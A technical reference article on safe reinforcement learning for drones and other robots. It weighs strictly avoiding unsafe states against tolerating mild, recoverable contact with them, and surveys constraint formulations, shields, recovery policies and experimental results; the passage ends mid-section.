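# Whether safe reinforcement learning should tolerate mild, recoverable contact with unsafe states

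## What counts as unsafe, and what counts as recoverable

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The learner acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm this process causes. Crashes in simulation do no damage, so the subject matters most for drones, legged machines, robot arms and other hardware that has to do some of its learning in the world. Safe exploration is the part of the problem that concerns training, when the learner has to try new actions while keeping the resulting harm small.

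Suppose a drone is learning to fly indoors. It may brush a wall at walking pace, wobble and carry on, or it may hit the wall at full speed and drop. Its designer marks contact with the wall as an unsafe state, meaning a hazardous one, whether or not damage follows. The designer can then choose between two rules. *Strict avoidance* forbids every unsafe state throughout training. *Tolerant exploration* allows incursions (stays in an unsafe state, however short) as long as they are mild and the drone can recover from them, usually up to some limit. Strict avoidance protects the propellers, but it may slow learning. It may also only delay the first contact until the drone is in use, flying faster and with no experience of walls. This late first contact is called *delayed exposure*.

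Whether a collision is recoverable depends on the controller as well as the impact. In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a 371-gram quadrotor with a soft frame into a rigid wooden panel. The stock autopilot regained control after 10 of 15 impacts at about 3 m/s, but after only 1 of 14 at 5 m/s. The frame is built to survive such hits, and the problem was in the software. Each impact reversed the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds, and the autopilot's estimator rejected the new, correct velocity readings. In one typical trial, the drone steered as if it were almost still while it flew backwards at more than 4 m/s. A learned recovery mode that ignores the position and velocity estimates regained control after 19 of 22 impacts at 5 m/s.

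A soft frame alone does not make a collision recoverable. In *Toward Impact-resilient Quadrotor Design*, Liu and Karydis (2020) switched off recovery control and flew their compliant drone into a wall at 2.3 m/s. The frame softened the impact, but the drone stuck to the wall for several seconds and then fell. Learning to recover can also depend on real collisions. Hermeler and colleagues trained their recovery mode in simulation, but they started it from post-impact states that they had recorded in 47 real collisions.

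### Writing the requirement down

A *state* in RL is a description of the situation at one moment. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) suggests describing a quadrotor's state by its pitch, roll and yaw, its velocities and its height. An *action* is what the learner does next, such as setting the speed of each rotor for a fraction of a second. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that is high when the task is going well. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the learner uses to pick an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ, a little below 1. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to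 another.

*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know. The usual methods choose some actions at random, so there is always some chance that one will be disastrous.

A designer who wants to limit that chance has to say what the limit applies to. The most common way is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a safety cost c alongside the reward r:

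maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the safety budget. This form permits some contact by design. Suppose c is 1 for each step in contact with the wall and 0 for every other step, there is no discounting, and d is 2 per flight. A drone that touches the wall for two steps on every flight meets the budget exactly, and so does one that flies 99 times without contact and then scrapes along the wall for 200 steps on the hundredth flight. The designer can make c rise with impact speed, so that one hard hit counts as much as many light brushes, but the limit still applies to the average.

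A different requirement caps the probability that a run contains any violation at all:

P( sₜ is unsafe at some step t ) ≤ δ

A limit on the probability of any unsafe step treats a graze the same as a crash, and one step of contact the same as fifty. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this relates to a cost budget, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number, so capping the expected number at δ also caps the probability at δ. The reverse does not hold, since a drone that touches the wall for ten steps on 5% of its flights has a violation probability of 0.05 but an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a small Crazyflie drone and a humanoid robot in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement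 Learning*. They treat this gap as a practical defect of the cost budget, because engineers tend to think in terms of the chance of a collision and the budget controls that chance only indirectly.

The strictest form sets a condition at every step, with probability 1:

P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1  for every t

If ξ is zero and every unsafe state has a positive cost, this permits no contact with unsafe states, which is strict avoidance. But if the designer assigns a cost of 0.1 to brushing the wall and 1 to crashing, and sets ξ at 0.2, the rule is still absolute, yet it lets the drone brush the wall indefinitely. Part of the disagreement over strictness and tolerance is about where to draw the line, and the formula leaves that to the designer.

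*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength. The strongest are hard constraints, which hold at every step, followed by constraints that hold with a set probability at each step. The weakest group, which includes limits on expected total cost, only encourages safety. Even a high per-step probability can leave a large risk over many steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of satisfying the constraint, a 100-step flight has only about a 37% chance of satisfying it throughout.

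The stage at which the requirement has to hold matters at least as much. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms built on total cost usually aim to meet the limit once training has converged and merely encourage safety before that, while algorithms built on a condition at every step typically try to meet it from the start. A drone trained on a budget of two contacts per flight may therefore make far more than two before training converges. The survey also notes that stricter requirements usually lower the reward. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, nonetheless call guarantees that hold only on average unsuitable for highly safety-critical work.

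Recent methods have narrowed the gap in timing. Mestres and colleagues prove that, if the first policy is safe, their algorithm keeps the violation small throughout training with high probability, with an error that shrinks as the learner collects more trial runs per update. They note that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof. Among stricter methods, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require each plan to satisfy the constraints under every sampled model of the robot's dynamics, and they report safe learning on real hardware.

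### Grades of danger

All of these formulas need a list of unsafe states or a cost for each one, and neither tells the learner which harmless-looking states lead to trouble. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, took up that problem with gas turbines in mind. They begin with a threshold τ on the reward and call a transition, a single step from one state to the next, *fatal* if its reward falls below τ. They then grade the states:

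- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that may be fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither.

A learner can visit critical states and come back, provided it makes no mistake there. It must never enter a supercritical one.

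Two components enforce this. The *safety function* estimates, before the learner acts, the lowest reward that would follow if it took the action and then handed control to a backup. Designers can rarely write such a function in advance, so the learner fits it to the data it has already collected. The *backup policy* is a controller that leads the system back to familiar, safe ground. Many plants already have one, in the form of the old controller. Where none exists, Hans and colleagues learn one with an altered version of the standard RL equation:

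Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

This version of RL scores a future by its worst reward, instead of by the sum of its rewards as ordinary RL does, so the controller chooses consistently modest rewards over high rewards interrupted by a single very low one. The learner explores in levels, trying every action it classifies as safe in the states near its starting point before it moves further out.

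The test was a simulated turbine with two variables, the fuel f and a "humming" h in the combustion chamber that damages the machine if it grows too strong. More fuel produces more power. The controller can change the fuel by at most 0.05 per step, and each step multiplies the humming by roughly 2f, so the humming grows when f is above 0.5 and dies away when f is below it. A reward below the threshold τ = −1 is fatal. By the simulation's equations, arriving at the state f = 0.95, h = 2 earns a reward of about 3.5, three times the average under the best possible policy. A learner that judged danger by its current reward would rate this state the best in the plant, although failure is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step from then on, the next rewards are about 2.8, 1.5 and −1.2, and the last is fatal. Any other choice burns more fuel and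 makes the humming worse.

Hans and colleagues strictly avoided fatal transitions with almost no loss of performance. Neither experiment crossed the threshold, and the policies derived from the data averaged between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. The quality of the backup policy did matter, since one learned from only 324 recorded transitions led the learner to rule out actions too early and explore a smaller area. But a deterministic simulation with two variables is a very easy test. The scheme is also less strict than it looks, because humming is itself harmful and the learner may produce any amount of it short of τ.

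### Safety as the ability to return

Another tradition defines safety by whether the robot can return home, regardless of reward. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration algorithms assume an *ergodic* world, where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" because some policy leads from every state to every other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can't recover from a crash. They therefore call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the robot, a return policy can bring it to its home state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check.

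They also show that a list of safe states cannot fully capture safety. In their counter-example, a safe policy and a disastrous one pass through the same state but differ in what they do there and how often. This matters for mild contact because a single contact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster may be acceptable, but repeating it ten thousand times is not.

Bıyık and colleagues require certainty instead of a probability. Their robot starts with a set of states known to be safe, which for a quadrotor might be various ways of hovering. Another state counts as safe if the robot can be certain of returning from it to that set in a finite number of steps, given what it has learned so far and a known bound on how sharply outcomes vary between similar states and actions. The algorithm expands the safe set by repeatedly adding any state from which some action is certain to lead into the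 set. Because the definition depends on what the robot knows, it excludes states from which the robot could return but cannot yet show that it can.

One of their two simulations is a robot that jumps along muddy ground. It moves freely near the origin and more sluggishly further out, and beyond a certain distance it cannot move at all. Nothing breaks, but the robot is stuck for good, and a learner that jumped at random ended up there after a few actions. The other simulation has hills too steep to climb back from, but the jumps are short and the nearer slopes push the robot towards the centre. Here random exploration never came to grief, and it did better than choosing at random among provably safe actions. The safety rule slowed the learner down and protected it from a danger it was unlikely to reach. (The full algorithm, which picks the safe action that removes the most uncertainty, beat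 both in each simulation.)

### Three words, three sets

A small grid can show the differences between "unsafe", "irrecoverable" and "fatal", which are easily confused. Here, "fatal" describes a state in which the system suffers damage it cannot undo, which is the more useful sense for hardware. A wheeled robot lives in a yard with two rows of three cells. The top row is its dock, some paving and a patch of ice. The bottom row is a rough wall, deep sand and a pit. The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways, and the designer has marked the wall and the pit as unsafe.

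| Cell | What happens there | Unsafe | Irrecoverable | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Paving | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Rough wall | The shell scrapes; the robot can drive off | Yes | No | No |
| Ice | The robot slides into the pit, whatever it does | No | Yes | No |
| Sand | The wheels sink; the robot is stuck but intact | No | Yes | No |
| Pit | The robot falls and breaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

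*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) gives a method for deciding what strict avoidance should forbid. It starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, adding any state from which every action has some chance of landing in the set. In this yard, the method adds only the ice, so the robot must stay off the wall, the ice and the pit but may drive into the sand and sit there for ever. A rule based on the ability to return forbids the ice, the sand and the pit but allows the wall. The two rules differ only on the sand, which never hurts the robot, and the wall, which hurts it slightly but doesn't trap it.

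In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) simulated a rover exploring a map of Martian terrain. When the rover checked that each state was safe but not that it could get back, it soon reached a spot with no safe path onward. When it checked only for a way back, its planner treated every state on the map as reachable, including the crater. The authors concluded that a rover needs both checks.

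Tolerant exploration depends on states that are unsafe but recoverable, such as touching a rough wall, and many published definitions have no category for them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one, as when a car has not hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) sorts states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe, with no overlap. For Goodall and Belardinelli, a state is recoverable only if a backup controller can bring the system back within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe set. None of these definitions counts a state as recoverable once the robot has touched the wall. They suit a shield, which replaces a dangerous action before the robot carries it out. Tolerance needs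 a looser definition, in which a state is recoverable if some available controller can return the system to a safe state, even after contact. That controller may be a recovery policy, a separate policy that takes over to do this.

### What contact is worth

Once the designer knows which states are unsafe but recoverable, there remains the question of whether to let the robot into them. The following inequality is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Tolerance pays if

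n(c + qC) < T + H

where n is the number of mild incursions, c the cost of each, q the chance that one turns severe, and C the cost of a severe one. On the right, T is the value of the training time saved and H the later harm that early exposure avoids. The left side is an expected total cost, the same kind of quantity that a CMDP limits, with the rare disaster priced in.

The expected harm from tolerating mild contact with unsafe states can depend far more on how often that contact turns severe than on how harmful it is when it stays mild. Suppose each contact does 1 unit of harm, a severe outcome adds 500, and training involves 200 contacts. If one contact in a thousand turns severe, the expected total is 300 units. If one in fifty does, the total is 2,200, and the mild harm accounts for only 200 of that.

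A better controller lowers q. If every failed recovery at 5 m/s counts as severe, the figures from Hermeler and colleagues give a q of 0.93 with the stock autopilot and 0.14 with the learned mode. With the made-up values used here, even a q of 0.14 gives an expected loss of about 69 per impact, which few training runs could justify. C can also change. In that laboratory, 10 of the stock autopilot's 13 failed flights ended in a safety net, so a failure did far less harm than it would have over a street. Where C is an injury to a person, no saving in training time justifies the risk, and strict avoidance replaces the inequality.

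It is also easy to underestimate q from a clean record. After n incursions without a severe one, q could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), and at that rate the expected loss over the next n incursions is 3C. On the other hand, the inequality is biased toward strict avoidance because it counts no loss from that rule's own failures, and a robot that relies on an imperfect model to avoid unsafe states will sometimes enter them. H is the hardest term to estimate, because measuring it requires training the same robot under both rules and then following it into use, including into the states that strict avoidance had kept it out of.

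## Drones kept out of contact by predicting where they could go

Strict avoidance requires judging an action before the robot takes it, by predicting where the action could lead. It works best when those predictions are accurate. Several of its strongest results come from quadrotors, whose free flight follows well-understood physics.

### Tuning a controller from inside the safe settings

One cautious approach leaves moment-to-moment control to an ordinary controller and lets the learner adjust only that controller's settings between flights. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 this way. The settings were two numbers, called gains, that determined how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from the target and to its own speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one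 metre. A flight scored lower the more the drone strayed from its target and the harder it had to correct.

The algorithm, a version of one called SafeOpt, starts from a pair of gains that flies poorly but stably. After each flight it updates a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried gains from the scores of tried ones. For any pair of gains a, the model gives a best guess μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a), which grows with distance from the gains already flown. The drone may fly a new pair only if

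μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ J_min

Here J_min is the lowest acceptable score, and β, which sets the degree of caution, was 2 in these flights. Suppose J_min is 0. A pair of gains with a predicted score of 3 and an uncertainty of 1 passes, because its pessimistic score is 1. A pair with a higher predicted score of 6 but an uncertainty of 4 fails, because its pessimistic score is −2. Each flight reduces the uncertainty around the gains it used, so a neighbouring pair that failed before the flight may pass after it.

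Among the pairs that pass, SafeOpt selects those that might be best and those whose results might allow more pairs to pass. The drone then flies with whichever of these has the most uncertain result. The AR.Drone's first flights therefore stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread out to the edge of the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best pair.

The grid held 10,000 pairs of gains, including some certain to crash the drone. In 30 flights the drone never used a pair that scored below the limit, and it ended with a fast, smooth response. An ordinary optimiser of the same family would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable, because their performance was the most uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not fly a version that was allowed a few bad pairs, so the experiment does not compare strict avoidance with tolerance.

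In this experiment, "unsafe" meant a score below a set limit. An unstable drone scores very badly, so the limit excludes gains that make the drone unstable, but it also excludes gains that only make it sluggish. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated safety from performance by giving each safety requirement its own prediction. One such requirement could limit how close the drone comes to an obstacle during the flight.

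The later paper also spells out how far the search can get. Let g(a) be the safety margin at setting a, and suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of change in the settings. (L is called a *Lipschitz constant*.) If the algorithm can measure the margin to within ε, then a tried setting a′ lets it certify a new setting a only when

g(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

With a margin of 0.5, an ε of 0.1 and an L of 10, the algorithm can certify settings up to 0.04 away. Near the edge of the safe settings, the margin falls towards zero, so the steps shrink too. Every setting within reach of a safe one is also safe, so the search cannot cross a strip of unsafe settings to a safe area beyond it. The guarantee therefore covers only the best setting in the area connected to the start. If much better gains lie beyond the strip, the algorithm will not find them or detect that it has missed them, unless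 someone supplies a second safe starting point or lets the drone fly a few bad settings to get across.

### Two reachable sets in a canyon

SafeOpt makes one choice per flight. A learner that chooses an action many times a second needs a check at every step, which a shield provides. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) at KTH in Stockholm fitted a shield to a Crazyflie 2.1, a very small quadrotor, and flew it through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. Contact with the walls was unsafe, and the shield was meant to prevent any. The walls push air from the rotors back at the drone, so the disturbances grow as the canyon narrows and leaves less room to absorb them.

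Before each action, the shield computes two sets:

- The *forward reachable set* contains every state the drone could reach within the next N steps if it takes the proposed action, for any disturbance within an assumed range.
- The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the drone could get back to its current state within N steps.

The shield accepts the action if the forward set touches no obstacle and lies entirely inside the backward set. The first condition rules out an imminent collision, and the second keeps the drone out of places from which it could not return to its current state. This applies the returnability idea over a few steps. Returning is only useful if the current state is safe. The argument for its safety is that the drone took off from a safe state and the shield has checked every action since.

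If an action fails either condition, a fallback controller acts instead and the learner skips its update for that step. The fallback was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that uses a linear model of the drone to balance error against control effort. Hadjiloizou and colleagues designed it for a drone without disturbances and did not prove that it would always bring the drone back.

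To run all this in real time, the shield represents each set as a *zonotope*, a symmetrical shape with flat faces that a computer can shift, stretch and add cheaply. With a linear model, one step of the forward calculation is

next set = A·(current set) ⊕ B·(possible actions) ⊕ W

where A and B describe how the drone moves, W is the range of disturbances, and ⊕ adds every point of one shape to every point of the other. When the shield checks a single proposed action, that action replaces the set of possible ones.

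A larger W makes the shield stricter. Suppose the drone is 6 cm from a wall and the proposed action would move it 2 cm closer. If disturbances could add up to 5 cm, the forward set extends 7 cm and the shield rejects the action. If disturbances could add only 1 cm, the forward set extends 3 cm and the first condition holds. A fixed W has to cover the largest disturbances of the whole flight, so it makes the shield too cautious for most of the rest.

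Hadjiloizou and colleagues therefore estimated the range of disturbances during the flight. At each step, they measured the disturbance as the difference between where the drone went and where the undisturbed model predicted it would go. A regression model used the recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next N steps. The shield used the mean plus or minus three standard deviations as its range.

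The team flew the drone through the canyon five times with a fixed worst-case range and five times with the learned one. They moved the target point forward in steps of 10 cm up to the entrance and 5 cm after that, each time only after the drone had held steady for half a second. They then divided the canyon into 2 cm cells and calculated the share of the learner's actions that the shield accepted in each. Averaged over the visited cells inside the canyon, the share was 24.99% with the fixed range and 63.1% with the learned one. These are not shares of all actions, because each cell counts equally however long the drone spent there. With the fixed range, the fallback controlled the drone for long unbroken stretches of the narrowest part and a short distance beyond it, while with the learned range it took over only occasionally.

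The canyon flights compared a very strict shield with a less strict one, both meant to prevent contact. They show that a better forecast can recover much of the freedom lost to strict avoidance. The paper concludes that the method has the potential not to compromise safety, but it gives no collision count for either setting.

The flights also don't show that the extra freedom helped the drone learn its task. The training loss was the distance between the learner's action and the fallback's, so a perfect learner would have copied the fallback, an LQR. Hadjiloizou and colleagues leave performance gains to future work. Rejected steps need not have hindered pure imitation, since the fallback still computed the correct action at each one. A learner that pursues a reward loses more, because it never finds out what reward a rejected action would have earned.

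Some shields replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which creates a problem for learning. A slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one can both be corrected to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell which was closer to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy than when the learner treated it as part of the environment, but with suitable remedies, shields in the policy could match or outperform those in the environment.

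### A learned way back

A shield with a backup controller has to forbid every state from which that controller cannot return to safety, even if a better controller could. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) therefore used RL to train the backup controller itself in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*.

Their method begins with a small base set of states around a steady flight condition, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the drone safe. It then uses RL to train a return policy that brings the drone back to this base set from further away. The reward is βᴺ if the drone arrives safely after N steps and zero if it enters an unsafe state first. The discount β is a little below 1, so faster returns get a higher reward, but any safe return gets more than a failure. With β at 0.99, the reward is about 0.90 for a safe return in 10 steps and about 0.61 for one in 50 steps.

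During the task, the shield repeatedly simulates what the return policy would do next. The drone's state counts as recoverable if the simulated flight safely reaches the base within a fixed time. The return policy is a neural network, but the method doesn't require proof that it flies well, because any state from which it fails is excluded from the permitted region. The task policy then trains with the shield as its final layer, which changes each proposed action to the nearest one that keeps a return possible.

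The hardest test was a simulated *power loop*, a vertical circle with a full flip. The circle had a radius of 1.5 m and was centred 2 m above the ground, so its top was at 3.5 m. Any height above 3 m was unsafe, so no drone could follow the whole circle safely. The learned return policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to this task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Near the 3 m limit, the learned policy could recover from 69.3% of states and the hand-designed one from 35.5%.

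Yun and colleagues trained each method from ten random starting points and tested each result on 1,000 flights. The position error below is the typical distance between the drone and the moving reference point, averaged across the middle half of the training runs.

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Position error | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with learned return policy | 100% | 0.59 m | None |
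| Same shield, hand-designed return policy | 100% | 1.34 m | None |
| Model predictive shielding (MPS) | 100% | 1.99 m | None |
| Barrier-function filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 3.71 m | None |
| High penalty for crossing | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Low penalty for crossing | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Cost budget (SAC-Lagrangian) | 58.6% | 1.94 m | 1.79 m |
| Cost budget (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 m | 2.41 m |

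Four methods never crossed the ceiling, but their tracking errors differed by a factor of six. MPS and CBF-RL tracked worse than a drone hovering at the centre of the circle, which would stay 1.5 m from its reference point throughout the loop. MPS did so even with a longer recovery time than the new method. CBF-RL limits how fast the drone may approach the boundary, and in this test its safety condition could act only through thrust, not rotation. Errors this large suggest that the drone skipped much of the loop under both methods, although a drone that flew the full circle late would also have large errors.

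The results also bear on whether strict avoidance worsens performance. The penalty methods come closest to tolerant exploration here, since they let the drone cross the ceiling but penalize it for doing so. With the hand-designed return policy, the strict shield tracked worse than both of them. With the learned return policy it tracked much better, although the low-penalty drone crossed the ceiling in more than half of its flights. Whether strict avoidance appeared to worsen tracking therefore depended on the quality of the return policy. But the comparison is not a fair test of tolerance, because none of the rival methods limited crossings to brief or shallow ones. The ceiling was also simulated, so crossing it did no damage and gave no experience of contact.

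Two further details matter for delayed exposure. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield after training, the share of safe flights fell from 100% to 0%. The task policy had learned to fly well with the shield in place and had not learned to stay below the ceiling by itself. The shield therefore has to remain in use for good. That is affordable in computing terms, at 0.62 milliseconds per decision, but it leaves the drone dependent on a component that has to keep working. (Adding the shield only after training also kept every flight safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse.)

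The return policy learned to fly back partly by failing. Its practice runs ended either at the base or in an unsafe state, and it learned from the difference between those outcomes. The failures did no damage because they happened in simulation. Without a good simulator, the same training on a real drone would involve the contact with unsafe states that the finished shield is meant to prevent.

### Where exploration without violations stops

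Each of these methods starts from something known to be safe and works outwards. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, asked how far any learner can explore this way if it may never break a constraint.

Their answer rests on two objects. The *uncertain model* lists, for every state and action, all the next states that the learner cannot yet rule out. The *feasible zone* is the set of state–action pairs from which the learner can stay safe for ever, whichever of those next states turns out to be real. The two depend on each other, because a more precise model allows a larger zone and a larger zone yields more data for the model. The algorithm alternates between them:

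1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It tries every action in that zone and records the true outcomes.
3. It uses those outcomes to rule out possibilities elsewhere, and returns to the first step.

The third step needs a link between what happens inside the zone and outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow without one. They use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the results of similar actions in similar states can differ. Suppose an action of strength 1 moved a robot 3 cm, and each extra unit of strength can change the result by at most 2 cm. An untried action of strength 1.5 must move the robot between 2 and 4 cm. If the unsafe region begins at 3.8 cm, the learner may not try that action. If that limit were 1.5 cm per unit, the range would be 2.25 to 3.75 cm and the action would be allowed.

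The process stops at an *equilibrium*, when the learner has recorded everything inside the zone and those records rule out nothing more outside it. No new action is then provably safe, although some of the excluded actions may in fact be safe. The learner also can't reach separate safe areas, for much the same reason as in SafeOpt, unless someone restarts it inside them.

Yang and colleagues measured the shortfall on three small simulated tasks, where they could compute the true feasible zone. None of the runs broke a constraint. The learner found all of the zone for a point mass moving along a line, 95.8% for a steered vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. They could not tell how much of the pendulum's missing 48% could not be found through safe exploration, because their program also uses an approximation. Ruling out every impossible outcome is computationally intractable,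 so the program removes only those that fail a simpler test.

Even the good results came under favourable conditions. The tasks had no random disturbances, and the researchers could start a run from any state, which is rarely possible with a drone in the air. For the point mass and the pendulum, they also gave the method an exact description of a small region around the resting point. Without that description, the method found 0.04% of the point mass's zone.

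The equilibrium is one of the clearest arguments for tolerance. Once a strictly safe learner reaches it, more data from inside the zone teaches it nothing new. A single mild incursion would supply data from outside, which might be enough to show that a whole neighbourhood is safe. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and it would help only if the incursion really were mild, which the learner also cannot prove in advance. The equilibrium also explains how delayed exposure can arise without any mistake in training. If a gust later pushes the robot out of the zone, it will have no experience of its own there.

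### How much error the model can have

All four approaches depend on an assumed limit on how much the learner does not know. The safety guarantee fails if that limit is too low, but the learner hardly explores if it is too high.

The point mass shows how narrow the workable range of estimates can be. Its true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. When Yang and colleagues assumed 1.90, about 10% too high, the learner still found the whole zone but took ten rounds instead of eight. When they assumed 2.00, about 16% too high, it found only 1.08% of the zone. They advise engineers to start with a high estimate and lower it until the robot can explore, but never below the true value, which is hard to do when that value is unknown.

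For SafeOpt the corresponding number is β. The proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues covers every setting tried during the run, with a probability the designer chooses, but it requires a β calculated from the noise, the data so far and a bound on how irregular the score function is (its *RKHS norm*). Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead. The AR.Drone's β of 2 was chosen this way. A setting whose predicted margin is three times its uncertainty passes with a β of 2 and fails with a β of 4. The proof therefore doesn't cover the drone's 30 flights without an unsafe setting. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per flight.

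Calculating β properly requires a bound on irregularity. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine, and their group's simulations produced significant safety violations when the bound was wrong. Their alternative bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a detailed simulator. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the irregularity from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it. These methods rely on weaker assumptions, but some assumption about the unexplored settings always remains.

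Hadjiloizou and colleagues assumed that disturbances in the canyon roughly follow a bell curve. Even if they followed it exactly, and the predicted mean and spread were perfect, a range of three standard deviations would miss about 0.27% of them. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is one miss every seven or eight seconds for each component of the disturbance, if the steps are independent. Most misses would be harmless, since the drone is not always close to a wall. But the range describes ordinary turbulence, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone.

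The canyon shield's second condition is also weaker than the paper's definition suggests. By that definition, the drone must be able to return to its current state whatever the disturbance. No controller can guarantee reaching one exact state in unpredictable air, so a strict calculation would reject every action. The paper's formula requires only that some disturbance within the range would allow the return. On that reading, an accepted action leaves a return possible but doesn't guarantee it.

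Yun and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the shield has an exact model of the drone's dynamics and that nothing random disturbs the drone. Their 100% record holds under those assumptions, and they list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work.

The bound on error is most likely to fail close to a surface, where the air is least predictable and the drone has the least room. If the drone touches the wall as a result, none of these methods models how it will behave, because each treats the unsafe region only as a place to avoid. Recovery then depends on the ordinary flight controller, and the stock autopilot that Hermeler and colleagues tested rarely recovered from a fast impact.

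## A simulated helicopter with an adjustable level of risk

Engineers who can't reliably limit a model's error can give up the guarantee and choose how much risk the learner takes. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a single number that controls how far the learner departs from a safe controller. In one of their four simulated tasks, the learner had to keep a helicopter hovering in wind. They trained it at five settings of that number, so the study compares stricter and looser exploration.

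The simulation uses twelve numbers to describe the helicopter's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The learner sets four controls. A flight lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes, and the reward becomes more negative the further the helicopter is from its target. The helicopter counts as crashed if it drifts more than 20 m from the target, exceeds 5 m/s along any main axis, rotates faster than two turns per second or tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation.

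### Error states and unknown states

García and Fernández use *error state* for a state that ends the run with damage to the learner or to something else, and *non-error state* for one in which a run finishes normally. This leaves no category for mild contact with danger. A helicopter 21 m from its target counts as crashed, as does one that has flipped over.

The other division depends on what the learner has experienced. The learner stores *cases*, each made up of a state, an action to take there and an estimate of the reward that will follow. A state is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of a stored case, and *unknown* otherwise. The distance between the current state s and a stored state s′ is

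d(s, s′) = √( Σⱼ (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)² )

where j runs over the twelve numbers. The algorithm gives known states a risk of 0 and unknown states a risk of 1. It assumes that every error state is unknown, but many harmless states are unknown too. The learner may enter unknown states, and this is how the method tolerates danger.

### From a safe copy to a better policy

The first stage of training copies a *baseline*, an ordinary controller that flies safely but poorly. In a known state, the helicopter takes the action from the nearest case, while in an unknown state the baseline chooses the action and the algorithm stores the result as a new case. The baseline chooses every action at first, and fewer as cases accumulate. For the helicopter, θ was 0.3, the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline flew.

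When García and Fernández tried a simpler way of copying the baseline, recording every step of 100 flights (600,000 cases), the resulting policy crashed continually. Small copying errors added up and took the helicopter into situations where the nearest case gave the wrong action. The selective method lets the copy make those errors and then records how the baseline responds. Its copy didn't crash, and it averaged −85,130 per flight, slightly worse than the baseline's −78,036.

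The second stage tries to improve on the copy:

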